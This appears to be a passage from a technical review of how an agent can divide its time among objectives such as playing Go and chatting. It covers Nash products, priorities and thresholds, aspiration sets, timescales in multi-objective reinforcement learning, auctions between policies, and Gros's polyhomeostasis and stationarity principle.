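*FairFRESH* (2026), a paper on food recommendations for households, includes a short proof of the same contrast. In one example, two people each receive one of two foods. The first person values them at 0.1 and 0.3, and the second at 0.2 and 0.5. The sum is highest when the second person gets the better food, since 0.1 + 0.5 is more than 0.3 + 0.2. If the first person reports the same tastes on a scale twice as large, the sum is highest when she gets the better food. The change of scale would not affect which allocation has the highest product.

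Fan and colleagues point out the practical advantage that nobody has to tune the relative sizes of the rewards. The advantage is more basic for an agent without a common scale, which can use the product without knowing how many units of chat equal a unit of Go. The product depends only on percentage changes within each objective, so the agent can weigh a 10% rise in the Go score against a percentage change in the chat score.

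But the designer still has to choose the weights. In the square-root example with general weights, the best time share turns out to be

$$t_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + w_2}.$$

A designer who wants Go to take 40% of the time must set its weight to 0.4 and the weight on chat to 0.6. In this case the rule returns the shares she put in, so she could have set them directly. The utilities affect the split when their curves have different shapes. For example, if Go has no diminishing returns ($u_1 = t_1$) but chat does ($u_2 = \sqrt{t_2}$), equal weights give Go two thirds of the time.

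Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on how the designer divides her objectives. She might split helpfulness into the number of questions answered and the number of visitors who leave satisfied. If both grow as the square root of the time spent chatting, maximising the product of all three utilities gives chat two thirds of the time instead of half.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the objectives stand for. If each represented a different person, two thirds would be a reasonable share for two people out of three. *Fair mixing* (2017) describes the product as a compromise between the sum and the max-min rule. When two of three people like only chat, the third likes only Go, and each person's utility is the share of time spent on what they like, the sum gives chat all the time, max-min gives it half, and the product gives it two thirds. *Fair mixing* also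 states that if a fraction of the group all like some option, their average utility should be at least that fraction. The product meets this guarantee, according to *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026). But when the objectives are a designer's own list, counting helpfulness once instead of twice treats nobody unfairly, so she cannot use fairness to decide how many objectives to include.

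The product also needs a meaningful zero. Suppose the designer adds 2 points to the Go score for the skill the program would have even if it never played, so that $u_1 = 2\sqrt{t_1} + 2$. Maximising the sum still gives Go 80% of the time, because adding a constant to the sum does not change which division is best. Maximising the product now gives Go only 25%. In a bargaining problem, zero is what each party gets if the talks fail. An agent choosing between Go and chat has no natural reference point like this, though "no time at all on this activity" is a plausible candidate. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem fixes neither the unit nor the zero of a utility function, so switching from the sum to the product stops the best division from depending on the arbitrary choice of unit but makes it depend on the arbitrary choice of zero.

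Several people may have to agree on the division. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) examines how a group can divide time or money among several uses when each member proposes a complete division. Of the rules it compares, averaging the proposals did best on fairness. If three operators want Go to take 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, the average is 40%. Averaging requires no utilities for Go or chat, but each operator must already know what division she wants.

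### Priorities, thresholds and aspirations

A designer can also avoid exchange rates by ranking the objectives. Under strict priority, the agent maximises the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, so changing the units doesn't change the result. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that learn to follow such a ranking, and gives Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example of a task in which some objectives should always come before others.

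If more time on Go always helps, an agent that gives Go strict priority over conversation will never leave the Go server, because even a tiny gain at Go outweighs any number of conversations. Strict priority is more useful when the top objective needs only part of the agent's time, as when a robot has to keep its battery charged.

Thresholds create that situation artificially. The designer sets a score that is good enough, as Maes recommended, and lets the agent work on other tasks once it reaches that score. With $u_1 = 2\sqrt{t_1}$ and a threshold of 1 for Go, the agent needs to spend 25% of its time on Go and can give the other 75% to chat. If the designer changes the units of the Go score, she converts the threshold too, so the division stays the same.

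Thresholds can be too demanding or not demanding enough. Scores of at least 1.8 for Go and 0.6 for chat would take 81% and 36% of the time, which together is more than the agent has. Scores of at least 1 and 0.5 would take only 25% each and leave half of the time unassigned. Combining thresholds with a ranking can handle both cases, since the ranking determines which threshold to give up and where to spend any surplus time.

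Combining thresholds with a lexicographic ordering of objectives makes learning difficult for an agent. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which breaks the long-run value of an action into its immediate reward and the value of the state that follows. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the equation does not hold in this setting and that the few earlier methods had no guarantees. Some could fail to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose repairs and a new algorithm that they think could overcome these problems.

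Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give up maximisation. Their agent receives an aspiration set, which contains all the combinations of expected totals that its user would accept. One example is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the totals into a single value, because the set already contains the acceptable trade-offs.

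The agent plans with a model of its environment and a few reference policies, whose expected totals mark out a region it can reach. After each step, it calculates which future totals would still satisfy the aspiration, then shifts and shrinks that set to fit within what it can still reach. For example, an agent with ten sessions, each worth 10 points on Go or on chat, might aspire to 40–50 Go points and 50–60 chat points. If it starts with four games of Go, its remaining aspiration is 0–10 Go points and 50–60 chat points, so it can plan on at most one more game.

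Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any achievable aspiration in expectation, provided that its model is correct and finite and the agent never returns to an earlier state. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions. When several actions would meet the aspiration, the agent can prefer cautious ones. Dima and colleagues value this because maximisers often take extreme actions that nobody intended.

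The guarantee covers only averages. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to play ten games or hold ten chats can expect 50 points on each objective, so it fulfils the aspiration in expectation, but it is certain to neglect one of the two activities. A designer might want to add a criterion that excludes such plans.

### When to take the average

Learning agents face the same question about averages. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy so as to collect more. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a list, one for each objective. The total that the agent collects over a run is also a list, $\mathbf{G}$, and the designer needs a function $u$ to turn it into one number. She can apply $u$ to the average list or average the values of $u$ over many runs:

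$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})].$$

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes scoring a policy's average outcome as the standard approach, but not the only one. An agent can instead score the outcome of each run and average the scores. The two methods rank policies identically when the score is a weighted sum, but can rank them in opposite orders when it is a product. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that yields either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal chances, and one that always yields slightly less than (0.5, 0.5). The random policy averages (0.5, 0.5), so it has a slightly higher Nash product of averages. But its product is zero in every run, so the steady policy has a much higher average product.

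Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, explain when each method fits. A company that processes many videos a day cares about average speed and power consumption, so it should apply $u$ to those averages. A patient who will undergo a treatment only once cares about how it turns out for her, so she should apply $u$ to each possible outcome and then average the results. A third method applies $u$ to the reward at every step and adds up the results. It suits harms such as car crashes, in which one violent impact is much worse than many light ones.

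The step-by-step method makes the product useless for an agent that does one thing at a time. An agent playing Go gains nothing on chat, and vice versa, so the product is zero at every step. The designer has to choose a longer period over which the activities should balance. If visitors wait no more than a day for an answer, alternating weeks of Go and chat is a poor plan, even if the monthly totals look ideal.

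More than one timescale may matter at once. Mertens and colleagues describe three employees who share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task, reduced according to her skill, plus random variation. The utility functions penalise doses above roughly 25 a day and 400 a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker receives 17.5 a day on average, the next 28 and the least skilled 56. Assigning the most skilled worker to it every day keeps her average dose below the daily limit but exposes her to about 525 in a 30-day month. Rotating the workers spreads the monthly dose, but some daily doses then exceed the limit. Mertens and colleagues show that the three methods lead to different policies for this problem, and argue that the field lacks a method for handling all the timescales together.

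The choice of method also affects how hard the problem is. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a policy whose average Nash product is arbitrarily close to the optimum, even when there is no randomness. There is an efficient algorithm for maximising the product of the averages.

An agent that balances its totals within a run must also remember what it has collected. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that buys dessert for a household and should know who got their favourite last week. Their learning algorithm takes past rewards into account when choosing the next action. In two simulated environments, it achieved a higher average product than the best weighted sum, and it beat a version of itself without this memory. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that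 such an agent still needs its reward signals after training ends. If nobody measures how well the chats went, the agent can't tell whether chat has fallen behind.

### Objectives with different time preferences

An agent also needs memory when its objectives discount the future at different rates. A chat session helps someone today, while an hour of Go practice may help only in later games. Pitis gives the example of an agent that must choose between work and play every day. A day of play is worth 0.5 now and loses half its value with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 now and loses only 10% of its value with each day of delay.

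Pitis adds up the two discounted values for four plans. Playing every day is worth 1.00, and working every day is worth 3.00. Playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20, while playing for two days first is worth 3.18. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it will face the same choice and play again. By choosing the best plan every day, it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four.

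Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining such objectives avoids the problem in general. By Harsanyi's theorem, overall value must be a weighted sum $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$. Seen from today, everything from tomorrow onwards contributes

$$w_1\gamma_1V_1 + w_2\gamma_2V_2,$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the daily discount factors of the two objectives. When tomorrow comes, the agent will rank the same plans by $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$. The two rankings agree for all possible plans only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2$. An agent whose objectives have different discount factors must therefore violate one of the axioms, change its mind, or let its rewards depend on what has already happened.

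Pitis recommends the last option. After each day, the agent multiplies the weight on each objective by that objective's discount factor. If both weights start at 1, on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. One more day of play before work would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. It needs to store only one extra number for each objective.

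The agent is now consistent, but it is bound by what it valued on the first day. The weight on play shrinks much faster than the weight on work and is less than 0.3% as large after ten days, so the agent will never play again. Pitis regards this as a serious drawback because preferences change and the agent's later preferences should count too. To address this, the weights can be reset at regular intervals or allowed to drift back gradually towards their current starting values. In a version of the example in which the agent comes to value an occasional day of play, a moderate drift makes it play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. Judged by the agent's first-day preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.200.

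The theorem matters less if a designer can use the same discount factor for every objective, because fixed weights then work. It also depends on Harsanyi's assumptions, including complete preferences. But the need for richer rewards is also supported by a result from Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, reported in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), that most multi-objective tasks cannot be expressed as a single reward that depends only on the current state and action.

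### Changing weights and new objectives

Designers may also want to change the trade-off after training. Many newer systems allow this by training a single policy that receives the weights as an input. The weights vary from episode to episode during training, so the policy learns how to behave under each combination. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) claims that both weighted-sum and Pareto methods fail when the weights shift while the agent is running, which is true of an agent trained for one set of weights but not of these newer systems.

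Several robots already use such policies. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), a humanoid robot trades off following commands against yielding to outside forces. The experimenters switched its weights twice within a trial, and it moved smoothly from one behaviour to the other without retraining. *PROMO* (2026) gives the operator of a real four-legged robot similar control. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second neural network sets the weights according to the robot's current state. To keep the robot from switching back and forth between priorities, the network updates the weights less often than the robot moves, and training penalises sudden changes.

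A policy that receives weights may still ignore them. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that the usual measures of success can miss this, because they mostly check whether the policy produces a good range of outcomes, not whether a higher weight on an objective leads to a higher score on it. The paper proposes ranking the weights and the resulting scores and measuring how well the two rankings agree. For an agent that plays Go and chats, the equivalent test would be to raise the weight on chat in small steps and check whether the chat score goes up.

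Somebody must still choose the new weights. *MATO* (2026), a method for language models, raises the weights of whichever objectives the model has neglected so far in its answer, but keeps them within a set distance of the weights the user chose. In *From Intents to Actions*, Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026) describe a system for mobile networks at Ericsson in which operators state goals in ordinary language. A language model translates each goal into objectives and constraints, an optimiser searches for weights that satisfy them, and a controller applies the weights to decisions that can take less than a millisecond. Fine-tuning raised the share of goals that the language model translated correctly from 11.3% to 98%. The optimiser adjusts the weights until the network meets its targets, so the weights do not express anyone's view of what matters. Demirel and colleagues have tested the system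 only in simulations.

These methods assume a fixed list of objectives, but Gros wanted a rule that could handle new activities with little extra work. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* describes one answer, CORe3, which adds a new output to its network whenever a new objective appears and learns to predict the rewards for every objective it has met. It can therefore keep performing well on earlier objectives after their reward signals disappear, which would also help an agent that needs rewards after deployment.

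### Auctions between policies

Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, give each objective its own policy. At regular intervals, every policy proposes an action and submits a bid. The highest bidder controls the agent until the next auction. When an objective appears or disappears, the system adds or removes one policy and leaves the others unchanged.

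To stop policies from bidding the maximum every time, Shabadi and Mallik subtract a penalty proportional to the bid from the policy's reward. The Winner-Pays rule penalises only the winner, while the All-Pay rule penalises every bidder. Each policy should then bid according to its control gain, which is how much better it expects to do if it wins the next interval than if it loses.

Under Winner-Pays, if the bidding limit is high enough and one policy's gain exceeds the others' by a sufficient margin, that policy wins in every equilibrium in which the policies do not randomise. Under All-Pay, with at least three policies, the equilibrium does involve randomising. If the two largest gains are $G_1$ and $G_2$, with $G_1$ the larger, the policy with the largest gain wins with probability

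$$1 - \frac{G_2}{2G_1}.$$

If the gains for Go, chess and chat are 10, 6 and 3, Go wins 70% of the time.

In the main experiment, a robot on a 30 × 30 grid feeds cats that wander and disappear if it doesn't reach them in time. Its score is the number of cats it feeds minus the number it misses. With eight cats, All-Pay averaged 72.5 and Winner-Pays 49.4 over ten training runs. The best single policy trained on the combined reward scored −14.2, and deep W-learning, an earlier method with separate policies and learned urgency scores, scored −10.3. The auction still worked well with up to 14 cats, although the policies had trained with only eight.

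Shabadi and Mallik also tested the auctions on two Atari games, treating each enemy ship as an objective. In Assault, All-Pay scored 577 and Winner-Pays 556, against 359 for a single policy. In Air Raid, the auctions scored about 3,900 and the single policy 3,549, but the single policy's results varied so much between runs that this difference is weak evidence. Shabadi and Mallik suggest that separate policies learn more easily because each has to work out only which of its actions led to its own reward. That probably explains more of the improvement in Assault than the bidding does, because the bids there were usually zero and chance therefore decided most of the auctions.

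Bidding mattered more in the task with the cats. Without a penalty, all the policies bid too high and performance fell. With a very large penalty, they stopped competing. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that the auction can favour one urgent objective over a larger group. For example, the robot may cross the grid for one cat that is about to leave while several others wait together in the opposite corner.

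The auction still needs a common scale. All the cats are worth the same, and the aim is to maximise the sum of the rewards, so the bids are in the same unit. If the designer measured chat in units ten times smaller, the control gain for chat in the example would rise from 3 to 30, and chat would usually outbid Go. Shabadi and Mallik assume that all the objectives belong to the same family and leave mixed families for future work.

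An alternative, used in auction-based scheduling, is to give each policy a fixed budget to bid for control. Each policy's objective is a condition to satisfy, such as reaching a location. The method originally handled only two objectives, but *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games* (2026) extends the underlying theory to more. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (2026) replaces the auction with a scheduler that picks among the policies at random. A designer could use budgets for Go and chat without comparing their rewards, since a policy can use its budget only to bid for control. But a larger budget gives a policy more control, so she would have to choose the budget sizes, just as she would have to choose weights.

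## Target distributions of activities and the stationarity principle

An agent can also divide its time by looking after its needs, as an animal does when it eats, drinks and sleeps. Homeostasis, the regulation of a single quantity such as blood sugar, suggests a simple rule for an agent with several needs: always do the activity whose need is least satisfied.

*When the goal is to generate a series of activities* (Koglin, Sándor and Gros, 2019) describes the classical approach, in which each activity has a satisfaction level and the agent attends to the activity with the lowest level.

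Suppose the Go level falls by 8 points every hour and the chat level by 6, and an hour of either activity adds 10 points to its own level. The agent will end up playing Go 60% of the time, because both levels then fall by 2 points an hour and stay equal. The designer has set no weights, but the rule compares the two levels, so they must be on the same scale. If she measured satisfaction with Go in units half as large, every Go number would double, and Go's share of the time would rise from 60% to 67%. The units don't matter only if the agent has exactly enough time for both needs. For example, if the levels fall by 6 and 4 points an hour, a 60/40 split keeps both steady in any units.

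The rule is also short-sighted because it responds only to the most pressing current need. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, adds foresight. *Drive* is the mismatch between the agent's internal state and a stable state, and the agent receives a reward whenever it reduces its drive. Such an agent might drink before it is thirsty because it is about to cross a desert. According to *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these agents provably learn to keep drive low in the long run if they discount future rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows how to solve some versions of the problem with a general planning method. But drive is a single number, so the designer of an agent with several needs must still decide how much a shortage of one counts against a shortage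 of another.

### A target for the whole mix

With polyhomeostasis, a term Markovic and Gros coined in 2010, the designer avoids this decision by setting a target for the mix of activities. She might want 40% of the agent's episodes to be games of Go and 60% to be chats, and she doesn't have to say how satisfied the agent is with either.

Unlike a body, which can stay at 37 degrees, an agent that aims to spend 40% of its time playing Go can only meet its target over time. At any moment it is either playing or chatting, so it has to switch between them. Gros (2013), in *Generating functionals for guided self-organization*, points out that a neuron has the same limitation, because at any moment it can only fire or not fire.

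The agent also needs a measure of how far its actual mix is from the target. Gros and his colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For an actual distribution $p$ and a target $q$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes, here Go and chat. If the target is 40% Go and the agent plays Go half of the time, the divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 0.112 - 0.091 \approx 0.020.$$

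It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and otherwise it is positive.

The formula weights each outcome by its frequency in the distribution that comes first, so the order matters. These are the divergences of four mixes from the 40–60 target:

| Actual mix | Actual first, $D(p\,\|\,q)$ | Target first, $D(q\,\|\,p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% Go, 60% chat | 0 | 0 |
| 50% Go, 50% chat | 0.020 | 0.020 |
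| 90% Go, 10% chat | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No Go, 100% chat | 0.51 | infinite |

Suppose the agent had to choose between the last two mixes. If the actual mix comes first in the divergence, the agent would give up Go, because an activity it never chooses adds nothing to the sum. If the target comes first, Go always has a weight of 0.4, and never choosing it makes the divergence infinite.

$D(p\,\|\,q)$, which puts the actual mix first, becomes infinite if the agent does anything the target excludes. $D(q\,\|\,p)$, which puts the target first, is only about 0.11 if the agent spends a tenth of its episodes on an excluded activity. A designer who mainly wants to prevent neglect should therefore put the target first, and one who wants to keep the agent away from certain activities should put the actual mix first.

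The order of the two distributions in the divergence makes no difference if the agent can match the target exactly, and it matters little near the target. Linkerhand and Gros (2012), in *Self-organized stochastic tipping in slow-fast dynamical systems*, note that the two divergences become equal as the distributions become more alike. Markovic and Gros (2010) put the actual distribution first, while the one divergence that Gros (2019) writes out has the target first.

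The divergence depends only on frequencies, not on the value of a game or a chat, so changing the units of either score does not affect it. For the same reason, it ignores similarities between activities. If the agent plays chess in the time meant for Go, the divergence rises as much as it would if the agent did something quite unlike Go with the same target and actual frequencies as chess.

### Neurons that cannot settle down

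Markovic and Gros studied polyhomeostasis in simulated neurons. The activity $y$ of each neuron ranges from 0, when it is silent, to 1, when it fires as fast as it can. It depends on the total input $x$ from other neurons:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ax+b)}}.$$

The gain $a$ sets how sharply the neuron responds to changes in its input, and $b$ sets how much input it needs to respond strongly. In the simulations, both change slowly in the direction that should bring the distribution of the neuron's activity over time closer to a target distribution. Each neuron adjusts $a$ and $b$ using only its own input and output.

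The target is an exponential distribution, in which the neuron is often nearly silent and rarely very active. Markovic and Gros chose it because it has the highest entropy for a given average activity, so a neuron with this distribution can transmit the most information.

*Intrinsic adaptation in autonomous recurrent neural networks* (Marković and Gros, 2011) starts with a single neuron that receives its own output as input and adapts towards a spread of firing rates over time. At first, its activity settles at a constant value, but the adaptation keeps raising the gain. Once the gain passes a threshold, the constant value becomes unstable and the activity starts to jump between low and high values. The paper explains that a neuron cannot produce a spread of firing rates by settling into a steady state, so the adaptation keeps it active.

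The same thing happened in fully connected networks of 500 neurons, where each connection was equally likely to excite or inhibit. Such a network normally has attractors, which are states it settles into. Adaptation, however slow, destroyed all of them. With an average target activity of 0.15, the network was quiet most of the time, with occasional bursts. With averages of 0.28 and 0.5, it was chaotic, so two copies that started in almost the same state soon behaved quite differently.

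The quiet periods at 0.15 resemble ordinary homeostasis, because the activity stays just below its target average. But the exponential distribution also includes a small share of high activity, which the bursts supply. The chaotic networks came very close to the target distribution, closer than the bursting ones.

In their 2011 paper, Marković and Gros found a third pattern, in which the neurons oscillated together when most of the connections were excitatory. The target does not determine the order in which a system moves through its states, so networks with the same target can have different rhythms.

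Linkerhand and Gros gave a single neuron a target distribution that more closely resembles a choice between two activities. The distribution had two peaks, so the neuron was supposed to spend most of its time either almost silent or almost fully active. No fixed values of the gain and threshold could produce both peaks well. When the neuron adapted very slowly, it stayed near one peak and spent too little time near the other. When it adapted faster, random variation in its input made it switch between the peaks, and its activity over time came closer to the target. The divergence from the target fell from 0.306 at the slowest adaptation rate to 0.109 at a rate 10,000 times as fast. At still higher rates, the neuron's threshold followed its input and the match became poor again.

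Markovic and Gros closed their 2010 paper by suggesting that the same approach could allocate a limited resource such as time, with a target percentage for each use. An agent that maximises a fixed reward also has a resting state, because once it has found the best option, it has no reason to leave it. An agent with a target mix has no such option, because the longer it stays with one activity, the further its recent mix moves from the target. Based on the result for the two-peaked target, an agent that corrects its mix too slowly may spend a very long time on one activity before it switches.

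However, a designer doesn't need chaos to keep an agent switching. A program that picks Go with probability 0.4 and chat with probability 0.6 will meet the target in the long run. So will a program that repeats a timetable of two games and three chats. The simulations show that switching can also arise from slow adjustments inside a system that has neither a timetable nor preset probabilities. This is more useful for understanding brains, which have no designer to supply either, than for building a program that can store the two probabilities.

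### How the stationarity principle works in learning

Gros bases his 2019 scheme on the principle that an agent should optimise the distribution of its activities rather than the activities themselves. He calls this the stationarity principle, a name that comes from earlier work on learning in neurons. The agent keeps changing what it does, while the statistics of its behaviour stay the same.

*A devil's advocate view on 'self-organized' brain criticality* (Gros, 2021) defines stationarity using a moving time window. Let $p_t(s)$ be the fraction of the $T$ hours before time $t$ in which some quantity had the value $s$. The process is stationary if this distribution is the same for every $t$. For example, a typical protein in a living cell has a half-life of about twenty hours, but the cell continuously replaces its proteins, so its composition hardly changes.

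While a neuron learns input patterns whose statistics stay constant, its connection strengths change, and so does the distribution of its activity. Once it has learned the patterns, both stop changing, so its output becomes stationary. Gros and Rodrigo Echeveste reversed this reasoning and derived a learning rule by requiring the output to become stationary.

In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. A stronger connection makes joint activity more likely, which strengthens the connection further, so it can grow without limit. This is a known problem, and modellers usually add a separate rule to prevent it. Echeveste and Gros (2014) wanted to solve it, and in *Generating functionals for computational intelligence* they obtained both the growth and the limit on it from a single principle.

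Their starting point is Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to a change in some parameter $\theta$:

$$F_\theta = \int p(y)\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y)}{\partial \theta}\right)^2 dy.$$

In their case, the change is a small increase in all of the neuron's connection strengths by the same proportion. For example, a neuron might be either on or off, and on 30% of the time. If making every connection 1% stronger raises this to 30.2%, the rate of change is 0.2 and the Fisher information is $0.2^2/(0.3 \times 0.7) \approx 0.19$. If the same increase raises it only to 30.02%, the Fisher information is a hundred times smaller, about 0.0019. When the Fisher information is zero, small changes of this kind no longer affect the neuron's output distribution.

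Statisticians often want Fisher information to be high, because a parameter is easier to estimate when the data are sensitive to it. Echeveste and Gros minimise it because they want to adjust a neuron's connections, not estimate them. They point out that maximising it would make the neuron's activity unstable, because every small fluctuation in a connection would change the output.

Replacing the exact Fisher information with an approximation that treats the connections separately gives a rule that each connection can follow using only local information. The resulting quantity becomes infinitely large as the total input grows, so minimising it also limits the connections.

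The rule worked in several simulations. In *An objective function for self-limiting neural plasticity rules*, Echeveste and Gros (2015) gave a neuron 100 inputs, one of which varied twice as much as the others, and the neuron learned to respond mainly to that one. They also trained a neuron on images of overlapping horizontal and vertical bars, and it learned to respond to a single bar, even if that bar had never appeared alone. In the 2014 simulations, a neuron learned new information when the statistics of its inputs changed, but it was slow to unlearn what it already knew.

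These results support using the principle to derive learning rules, but they only weakly support using it to choose activities, because the neurons were extracting patterns from their inputs and had no tasks to divide their time among.

### A constant mix and a chosen mix

The name "stationarity principle" covers two different ideas, that a distribution should stop changing and that it should match a target. In the neurons that learn by minimising Fisher information, the output distribution stops changing, but it depends largely on the inputs, and the designer specifies at most its average in advance. In polyhomeostasis, the designer specifies the whole distribution.

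Gros's papers use both definitions, one based on a target distribution and the other on stationarity. In 2019 he described the principle as aligning one distribution with another, and cited the work on learning. In the same year, Koglin and colleagues described it as the requirement that the statistics of an agent's activities become constant over long periods, which involves no target. Echeveste and Gros class minimising Fisher information as polyhomeostatic optimisation, in the broad sense that it optimises a whole function rather than a single number.

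Suppose an agent picks Go with a fixed probability $q$ each time and chat otherwise, and the two tasks themselves do not change. In the long run, a fraction $q$ of its episodes will be games of Go, and that fraction will stay the same from month to month. The distribution of activities is therefore stationary whether $q$ is 0.4, 0.99, or even 1, when the agent only plays Go. Because stationarity doesn't determine whether the agent should play four games of Go for every six chats or follow some other split, someone has to specify the target distribution.

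Stationarity is harder to maintain when the activities change. Suppose 40% of the agent's episodes are games of Go, and it wins half of them, so 20% of all its episodes end in a win. If it improves until it wins 80% of its games, wins will make up 32% of its episodes. To bring them back to 20%, it would have to cut Go to 25% of its episodes. Whether it should depends on whether 20% was a good figure. A designer who wanted the agent to win more would welcome the rise to 32%.

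A target mix also needs a timescale, just as the product of utilities does in multi-objective optimisation. An agent that alternates between a week of Go and a week of chat is stationary over any two-week window but not over a single day.

"Stationary" has two other meanings in decision theory, both largely unrelated to Gros's principle. One comes from reinforcement learning, where a stationary policy is a rule that depends on the agent's current state and not on the date. Such a policy may or may not produce a mix of activities. "Always play Go" is stationary but produces only one activity. A timetable that assigns Go to the first two hours of each day and chat to the next three gives the agent the same mix every day, but it is not a stationary policy unless the state includes the time of day.

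In economics, an agent has stationary time preferences if delaying two plans by the same amount never reverses its ranking of them. The agent in Pitis's example, which keeps putting off work until tomorrow, violates this condition. The condition concerns how an agent compares rewards at different dates, and an agent that meets it could still do the same thing every day.

### A robot arm that moves on

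Koglin and colleagues tested self-generated switching on a simulated two-joint robot arm that moves in a plane, where three objects drift slowly within its reach. The arm should approach one object, follow it for a while, then leave and look for another. Koglin and colleagues treat following each object as a separate activity.

The arm moves like a ball rolling over a landscape in which each object sits at the bottom of a hollow. Friction would normally bring the ball to rest in a hollow, but here the friction changes over time. While the arm is far from every object, it loses energy and settles towards one of them. After it has stayed close to that object for some time, the friction reverses and adds energy until the arm breaks away. The arm then moves irregularly until the friction returns to normal and it approaches an object again.

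Koglin and colleagues compared three control rules for reversing the friction. The "exponentially damped" rule makes the friction fade as the arm moves away from the objects and change direction gradually while the arm stays close to one. The "trailing potential" rule uses a running average of how close the arm has been to the objects. The "adapting threshold" rule raises a threshold while the arm is near an object, and the arm gains energy once its position in the landscape is below that threshold.

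| Control rule | Share of time following an object | Chance that the next object is a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially damped | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Trailing potential | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Adapting threshold | 0.44 | 0.14 |

All three rules made the arm alternate between following and exploring, as intended, but it usually returned to the object it had just left. If it had picked one of the three objects at random each time, it would have switched objects two thirds of the time. If the chance of switching is the same after every visit, a chance of 0.17 means that the arm visits the same object about six times in a row on average, and 0.07 means about fourteen times.

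With deeper hollows, the arm spent more time following objects but was less likely to switch from one to another. Adding objects made switches more common but had little effect on the time spent following. The behaviour also persisted under other changes, including a test with eight objects that moved up to five times as fast.

With a single motionless object, the arm settled into a regular cycle of leaving the object and returning. An instability in its motion drives it away, whether or not there is a better use of its time. Here the arm had nothing else to do, though an observer who saw only the departures might think it had chosen to do something else.

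Koglin and colleagues regard the arm as an implementation of the stationarity principle, because it visits the objects in an irregular order while its long-run statistics stay constant. The arm cannot distinguish the three objects, so over a long enough period it spends the same share of its time near each. This equal division follows from the symmetry of the set-up, so no designer had to choose a target distribution or decide how following one object compares with following another. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can keep switching, but does not show how it should divide its time between tasks as different as Go and chat.

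Koglin and colleagues suggest that one might add a target by giving each object its own bias. The bias would make the object's hollow deeper or shallower and so change how strongly it attracts the arm. With suitable biases, the arm might follow the objects in a given order or in given proportions, but the team left this to future studies.

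## Time allocation via emotional stationarity, step by step

In time allocation via emotional stationarity (TAES), which Gros proposed in 2019, the designer decides how often the agent should find an episode satisfying, challenging or boring. The agent then works out how much Go, chess and chat will produce those frequencies, so the designer does not have to set a target mix of activities in advance.

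### Emotions as labels

The "emotions" in TAES are functions that take the record of a finished episode and return a label. In Gros's board game examples, winning is satisfying, especially in a complex game. A game is challenging if the program's chance of winning dropped dangerously low for a while. It is boring or relaxing if that chance stayed high throughout or the game went on too long.

The program already computes most of what these labels require. Gros suggests classing a game as boring if the program's estimate of its chance of winning stays above, say, 70%. The program also builds a tree of promising continuations while it searches for a move. A widely branched tree contains many good moves, unlike a tree with a single main stem, so a game with many branched trees could count as challenging.

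Gros wants synthetic emotions to reproduce what emotions do, whatever they are like from the inside, so the program does not need to feel bored. His criteria need not resemble any human emotion, and familiar names serve only to make a robot's behaviour easier to understand. He uses "feeling" for the conscious experience of an emotional state, and thinks people have feelings because feelings let them control their own values. For example, someone who notices a craving for unhealthy food can resist it. A program running TAES cannot do anything similar, because it labels its games but never reconsiders which labels it should seek.

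Gros borrows the generality of human emotion. A person can be frustrated by a difficult violin passage or a speeding ticket, so one emotion can classify events that have almost nothing else in common. In 2010, Gros called emotions an "intermediate layer" that greatly simplifies an agent's choice among policies. TAES simplifies the choice in a similar way, because the agent keeps three frequencies for each activity and does not have to estimate how much an afternoon of chess would benefit it over a lifetime.

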